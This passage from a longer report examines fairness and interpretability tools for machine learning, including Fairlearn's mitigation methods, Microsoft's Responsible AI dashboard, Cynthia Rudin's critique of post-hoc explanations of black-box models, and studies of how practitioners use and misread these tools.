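Suppose the rule is demographic parity, the data has equal numbers of men and women, and the model approves too many men. An ordinary mistake carries a penalty of 1. At some point the algorithm might add 0.3 to the penalty for approving a man and subtract 0.3 from the penalty for approving a woman.

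| Training case | Cost of rejecting | Cost of approving | New label | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man who repaid | 1 | 0.3 | Approve | 0.7 |
| Man who defaulted | 0 | 1.3 | Reject | 1.3 |
| Woman who repaid | 1 | −0.3 | Approve | 1.3 |
| Woman who defaulted | 0 | 0.7 | Reject | 0.7 |

The label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. Women who repaid therefore count almost twice as much as men who repaid in training the next model, which will approve more women. If the adjustment rose above 1, rejecting a man who repaid would have the lower cost, and his label would flip.

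Bird and colleagues say the process usually takes 10 to 20 rounds. Almost any algorithm can be retrained this way, as long as it accepts weighted data. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, explains that the algorithm does not need information about the fairness rule or the sensitive feature.

The result can be a random mix of models because sometimes no single model satisfies the rule. A small change in the penalties can switch the best model from one that approves men 6 percentage points more often to one that approves women 2 points more often, with nothing in between. Using the first model for a randomly chosen quarter of applicants and the second for the rest makes the average gap zero. Mixing also allows better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. But two identical applicants can get different answers purely by chance, which would be hard for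 a lender to defend.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a grid search. It trains one model for each of a range of fixed penalties for violating the fairness constraints, and lets the user pick a single model. This is practical with two groups, because demographic parity requires a search in one dimension and equalized odds in two. With four groups, the searches require three and six dimensions, which the researchers consider impractical.

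The guarantees are weakest for small groups. In most cases the possible gap on new data shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it could be ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for one of 10,000. The method also cannot enforce some definitions of fairness, such as calibration, which requires that a predicted risk of 20% means the same thing in every group.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the main method on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. It generally matched or beat three older methods. Reweighting the data only once often left large gaps. Separate cut-offs removed the gaps but sometimes caused more errors. Almost every method reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch occupation data, where errors rose the most. The developers ran these tests themselves and judged fairness by the same measures that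 they had built the method to optimize.

Fairlearn later added other kinds of methods. CorrelationRemover changes the input columns to remove their linear correlation with the sensitive feature. Adversarial training trains one neural net to make predictions and a second to infer the sensitive feature from those predictions. The first net is also trained to increase the second's error.

### What changed for loan applicants

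Dudík and colleagues applied the grid search to the loan data, so their result is one fixed model and not a random mix.

| Measure | Original model | Separate cut-offs | Grid search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, women | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| False positive rate, men | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| False negative rate, women | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| False negative rate, men | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
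| Equalized odds difference | 0.08 ± 0.007 | 0.01 ± 0.022 | 0.01 ± 0.021 |
| Weighted error | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Both methods clearly reduced the gap, but the 0.01 figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the real difference could be 0.03. The margin is wide because only 8% of the test applicants defaulted, which leaves few cases for estimating false negative rates. The researchers also reported the grid search model with the lowest difference, and if they chose it using the test data, the figure is likely somewhat too low.

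The averages don't show who gained and who lost. The grid search model turns away 5 more of every 100 women who would have repaid, but only 2 fewer of every 100 men who would have. It also approves fewer of the women who would have defaulted, which Dudík and colleagues count as a benefit because a default can ruin a person's credit or lead to bankruptcy. Their measure treats the two errors as equally harmful to applicants, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Making one group worse off to achieve equality is called levelling down. According to its *Release Notes*, Oracle changed its own fairness toolkit in April 2024 to avoid this.

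The grid search model does not need an applicant's sex to make predictions, but its legal position is also uncertain. Its training used sex, which Dudík and colleagues say might be a problem under anti-discrimination law. Its inputs also included features related to age and marital status, whose use the law restricts. Only people who receive a loan can default on it, so the data presumably leave out applicants whom lenders refused, much as the pneumonia records left out patients treated at home.

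### Independence from Microsoft

Fairlearn adopted neutral governance in 2021 and has been a community project since. Microsoft kept the original dashboard and developed it separately. The company's staff remained important to Fairlearn. Three of the six maintainers who wrote the 2023 paper worked at Microsoft, and a fourth had recently left for Google. The project's website now lists nine maintainers, including these six.

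Fairlearn's maintainers believe nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee that it is fair, because the causes of unfairness are partly social. Weerts and colleagues add that the right response may sometimes be to argue against deploying a system at all. The user's judgement in applying the toolkit is therefore important.

### How practitioners use fairness toolkits

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared what these toolkits offered with what people in industry needed. According to Thirunahari's slides on the paper, the shortcomings included compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools and inadequate documentation.

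In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked 11 practitioners to think aloud as they worked with Fairlearn and AIF360, a similar toolkit from IBM, and then ran a survey. Participants copied example code, dropped sensitive features from their data and recast their problems to fit the tools. Dropping a sensitive feature is a tempting mistake, because other columns can carry related information. The loan model was not given the applicants' sex and still had a gap of 8 points. Deleting the column altogether also makes the gap impossible to measure. Recasting a problem risks measuring the gap for a decision that nobody actually faces.

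Few public projects appear to use fairness toolkits for more than measuring bias. In March 2025, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for projects that used any of seven fairness toolkits (*Fairness Set and Forgotten*, 2025). They found 1,096, but nearly half were teaching materials or copies of research experiments, and only 20 qualified as separate, practical machine learning projects. Those 20 contained 106 calls to the toolkits, of which 99 measured bias and 7 tried to reduce it. Fairlearn's measuring functions accounted for 50 of the calls and its cut-off method for one. None used its reductions method, which the package was created to provide.

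Developers also tended to add the measurements early and then leave them unchanged, which is a poor way to monitor a model whose data or users may change. However, the sample is weak, because some projects may be student coursework. Ten of the 20 started between September and December 2024 and stopped by 17 December, and two have what looks like the same university course code in their names. The search also could not cover companies' private code and missed functions that programmers had renamed. The finding still fits what Dudík and Wallach had learned from practitioners years earlier.

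### The latest release and language models

*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 fairness toolkits on GitHub and found that some were maintained much better than others. Fairlearn is still active, though it has slowed from seven releases in 2020 to one or two a year since 2022. A comparison on Fairlearn's website in June 2026 dates AIF360's latest release to April 2024 and that of Google's What-If Tool to October 2021.

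Fairlearn's latest release, version 0.14.0, came out on 8 June 2026. Its changes were mainly maintenance, such as support for Python 3.13 and a newer version of the scientific library SciPy. By August the developers were working on version 0.15, and the documentation listed no module for language models.

In 2020 Bird and colleagues hoped to extend the toolkit to language and images. Six years later the project's website still says its developers have not looked at using it on image or text data. But a user can assess a language model that makes a definite decision, such as accepting or rejecting a job application, because MetricFrame needs only the decisions, the correct answers and the applicants' groups.

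Open-ended text is harder to assess because there is usually no single correct answer from which to calculate an error rate. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) points out that researchers developed the common fairness frameworks mostly for structured data and specific uses, such as predicting loan defaults, while people use language models for many different tasks. Other toolkits have started on narrower questions. In March 2025, Oracle added a test of whether a language model produces more toxic text about some groups than others, and FairBench's *Assessing LLMs* describes how to insert different groups into the same prompt and compare the answers.

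## The Azure dashboard and the dispute over explaining opaque models (2019 to 2026)

Microsoft combined both toolkits in the Responsible AI dashboard. The company introduced it in December 2021 and made it generally available on 10 November 2022 in Azure Machine Learning, its cloud service for building models. Fairlearn supplies the comparisons between groups and InterpretML supplies the explanations. Microsoft argued that people who use one tool to find a fairness problem need another to look for its cause, and that moving data and models between separate tools is slow.

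### One model through the dashboard

In *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*, Minsoo (2022) demonstrates the dashboard on an invented problem in which a company wants to give a limited group of programmers access to the language model GPT-2. The company trains a linear regression on made-up records of programmers with past scores from 0 to 10, and grants access to anyone with a predicted score of at least 7. The records include each programmer's age, location, employer, years of experience and whether they indent code with tabs or spaces.

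Error analysis comes first, dividing the cases by their features to find where the model does worst. In this example, it does worst among programmers in Antarctica who rarely contribute to shared projects and do not use C, PHP or Swift. The user can save this group and examine it in every other part of the dashboard. The fairness view uses Fairlearn to compare predictions and errors between groups. The invented data has no column for sex, but a user could compare age groups or regions.

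Charts of the data show low past scores for people in Antarctica and people who use tabs. Minsoo concludes that the model will unfairly favor people who use spaces and live elsewhere. That is plausible for tabs, which have little to do with skill, but the charts cannot show whether the Antarctic programmers deserved their scores. The explanations then rank the choice of tabs or spaces far above operating system and programming language.

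Two more packages address "what if" questions. DiCE looks for small changes to a person's record that would move the prediction into a chosen range. For one low-scoring programmer, its suggestions included switching to spaces for indentation, which would change the model's prediction without improving the programmer's skill. EconML estimates how a change would affect the real score. It estimated that contributing to one more shared project raised the score by 0.095 points on average, so someone a full point short would need to contribute to 10 or 11 more. These estimates come from historical records, and an unrecorded cause could distort them, much as the asthmatics' faster treatment distorted the pneumonia models.

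Users can export the results as a PDF scorecard for managers or auditors. Minsoo's sample settings set a target average error of at most 2 points. A model could meet that target and still reject many programmers who deserve an 8.

The dashboard works only with tabular data and with models that follow scikit-learn conventions. It displays at most 5,000 rows, and Microsoft tells users to downsample larger datasets. This is a serious limit when assessing small groups. In a random sample of 5,000 loan applicants, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have about 50 members, and if 8% of them defaulted, the group's false negative rate would be calculated from about four people. The dashboard does not fix the problems it finds, and Microsoft refers users to separate tools such as Fairlearn for mitigation.

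### What the explanations describe

SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features without i, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the prediction, and averaging over every possible order.

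The hospital-stay model from the section on InterpretML predicts 12 days for an older patient with a fever, 6 more than average. If age is considered first, it raises the prediction from 6 to 9, and fever adds another 3. If fever is considered first, it raises the prediction to 8, and age adds 4. SHAP averages the two orders, which credits age with 3.5 days and fever with 2.5. The EBM divides the same 6 days into 3 for age, 2 for fever and 1 for the combination. SHAP's numbers are correct, but they split the combined effect between the two features, so a reader cannot see that fever adds more days for older patients than for younger ones.

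Twenty features can be combined into more than a million sets, so SHAP needs shortcuts. For decision trees, it can calculate the values quickly by following the branches.

A ranking for the whole model usually averages the size of these scores over many people, which can hide rare effects. A condition that raises the score by 2 points but affects only one patient in 100 has an average of about 0.04, so it would rank below a feature that moves every patient's score up or down by 0.1.

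According to Microsoft's March 2026 documentation, the dashboard explains a customer's tabular model with Mimic Explainer, which trains a LightGBM model, known as a surrogate, to reproduce the original model's predictions. The dashboard then applies SHAP's tree method to the surrogate rather than to the customer's model, so the explanation is only as good as the surrogate's imitation. LightGBM combines so many trees that people need SHAP to read it, although Microsoft describes a surrogate as "intrinsically interpretable".

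The method suits Minsoo's example badly, assuming the dashboard already used it in 2022. A linear regression is already a glass-box model, and the dashboard would have replaced it with one that is harder to interpret before producing an explanation. It would presumably replace an EBM too, although InterpretML can display the EBM's exact curves. Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* describes an older Azure package that offered surrogates but could also run SHAP directly on the customer's model.

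### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to this approach for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should use a readable model from the start, because on structured data with meaningful features it is often as accurate as a black box.

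Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team read the results, found mistakes in the data and corrected them, and the most accurate models were simple ones built this way. Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs. A program called CORELS produced three rules that had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for:

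- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks make an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it.

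The accuracy claim holds up well for many tabular problems but poorly for some, as the EBM's mixed results in TabArena showed. Rudin would object that benchmarks use fixed datasets and so miss the benefit of finding and correcting errors in the data. But a team can also use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the corrected data, which gives the black box the same benefit.

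Rudin's standard of readability is also stricter than InterpretML's. Rudin accepts models that add up separate effects, as an EBM does, but notes that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. Both hospital models that Caruana's group built contain far more effects than that.

Rudin admits that readable models can take more computing, expertise and analyst time, and proposes two possible rules to encourage them. The stronger one would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. InterpretML makes the weaker rule easy to follow for tabular data, since an EBM can often train in minutes.

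### Is an explanation that is right 90% of the time any use?

Rudin's second argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Rudin concludes that nobody can trust the explanations or, therefore, the black box.

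The argument applies to surrogates such as the dashboard's, which imitate the model, but less well to SHAP values calculated directly from a model. The 3.5 and 2.5 days in the hospital example are exact, but nobody could rebuild the model from them. They are a summary, like an average, which can be correct without replacing the data. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

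If a lender's model rejects 10% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time but explains none of the rejections. A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is the news organization ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. If so, the linear model could predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS produced them.

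On the other hand, a lender with access to both models could compare their answers for each applicant and discard the explanation whenever they differ. Even when the answers match, though, the explanation could still give the wrong reasons.

An analyst can test a surrogate's explanation on the black box itself. If the surrogate suggests that asthma lowers the risk of death, the analyst can change "asthma" from no to yes in some patients' records and see whether the original model's predicted risk falls. A surrogate that is right 90% of the time would be useful for finding explanations to test. It would be a poor basis for telling applicants why they were rejected, because 100 out of every 1,000 would get a wrong explanation that they couldn't check.

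The last step of the argument, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, is the weakest, because people can trust a model that has performed well in tests even without an explanation. But good test results can be misleading, since testing on records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger of the asthma pattern. Rudin's conclusion is therefore strongest when using the model would change the conditions that produced its test data.

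### When there is no readable alternative

The best argument for post-hoc methods is that developers cannot always train a glass-box model. Even Caruana accepts them when there is no training data or when someone else supplied the model. A hospital that buys a risk model may be unable to see inside it or retrain it, but can still enter patient records and study its predictions. The Azure dashboard offers little help here, because it requires the training data and a model file that Azure can load.

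Rudin believes that developers can build some kinds of readability into image models without losing accuracy, but concedes that readability is much harder to define for images. For programs that find objects in pictures, Microsoft's documentation lists D-RISE, a method that needs no access to the program's workings. It covers random parts of an image, records how much the program's score changes, and produces a map of the areas that affected the score.

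Such maps can show which parts of an image a model used without showing how it used them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph, one explaining why it might contain a Siberian husky and the other why it might contain a flute, and they look nearly the same.

That can still be enough to find a mistake. Rudin describes a neural net for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. A map highlighting that word would expose the problem even if it explained nothing else. Rudin agrees that an explained black box would have revealed it.

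### What data scientists noticed in the charts

Both sides assume that people will understand the charts and act on them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, tested this assumption with data scientists. The team included Caruana and others who had built InterpretML, so they were partly testing their own product.

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise using census data, in which a model predicts who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Eleven people at a large technology company took part. Six used a GAM from InterpretML and five used SHAP charts of a LightGBM model, and the two models were about equally accurate. Each person got a printed tutorial and could explore the data freely.

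| Problem | How the researchers introduced it | Noticed by (of 11) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant columns | Included education twice, in two formats | 3 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Grouped weekly working hours into broad ranges | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked if the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
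| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model using 20 errors | 8 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The average also overstates how much the charts helped, because participants were asked directly about the two problems that most of them noticed, and a careful person could answer the question about old data without looking at a chart. For the other four problems, which were hidden in the data, participants succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts.

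The altered ages produced a spike at 38. One participant using the GAM saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This is awkward for supporters of glass-box models, because the chart showed exactly what the model had learned and the participant took it as a fact about income. In the pneumonia project, by contrast, the researchers took a strange rule to doctors who knew why the model had learned it.

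Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. Each person saw charts from one tool. About half saw versions in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

With both the normal and the scrambled charts, GAM users answered more questions correctly than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood the charts, and found the task less demanding. The researchers made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two could be significant by chance, but a difference that appears with both kinds of chart is probably real. The two groups saw different models and different chart designs, so a clearer design could explain some of the GAM's advantage.

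People who saw scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, and GAM users reacted more strongly than SHAP users. But few people in any group wrote that something looked wrong, and one person who saw scrambled SHAP charts wrote that the pattern made "actual sense". Scrambling also made no significant difference to how ready people thought the model was for use, and about two-thirds overall rated its readiness highly.

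Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on charts of single predictions, and 1.9% could do so for charts of single features. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many thought the scores were the model's predictions.

More experienced people read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, so experience accounts for about 7% of the variation in confidence, though Kaur and colleagues call the link strong. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

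The results support Rudin's preference for readable models over SHAP, but they weaken the idea that readability is enough, because people can still misread a glass-box model even though its explanation matches the model exactly. The results are also a warning for the Azure dashboard, where users have to remember that the SHAP scores they see describe a surrogate model rather than their own. A careful team could probably find more than the survey suggests, since its participants could not explore the data themselves or consult colleagues or subject experts.

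### The dashboard in 2026

Microsoft has kept the dashboard while removing an older alternative. In *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, Smith (2025) asked on Microsoft's support site in March why the charts had disappeared for models from AutoML, a service that chooses and trains models automatically. A Microsoft moderator replied that the company had retired the feature on 15 March, after announcing the change 18 months earlier, and told users to switch to the Responsible AI dashboard. But in December 2025 Microsoft still listed the dashboard as not supporting AutoML models in MLflow, the format it requires. Some of these users therefore seem to have lost their charts without a working replacement.

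The dashboard also depends on version 2 of Azure's software development kit (SDK), the code library customers use to control the service. Microsoft set 30 June 2026 as the end of support for version 1. *Azure ML*, a help page from the business software company Board, confirms that support ended then and that Board dropped its own Azure feature as a result. Existing version 1 programs keep running, but Microsoft warns that they could face security risks or stop working if the service changes. In August 2026, Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China still listed the dashboard among the reasons to use version 2.

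Development of the dashboard's open-source code appears to have slowed or stopped. piwheels' *responsibleai* lists 20 releases of the main package between August 2022 and July 2024, and none after that as of March 2026. InterpretML and Fairlearn, which the dashboard combined, both had new releases in 2026.

Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page still offered the dashboard, Fairlearn and InterpretML in March 2026, alongside newer tools for generative AI. The company has shifted its attention towards AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the section on technical tools for developers covers ways to identify agents, restrict their actions and test their behavior, but doesn't mention Fairlearn or InterpretML. Microsoft also writes there that developers of traditional machine learning could often assess risk by looking at one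 model, its training data and a defined use. It considers this approach less effective for agents, which combine several models and tools and can change their behavior during use.
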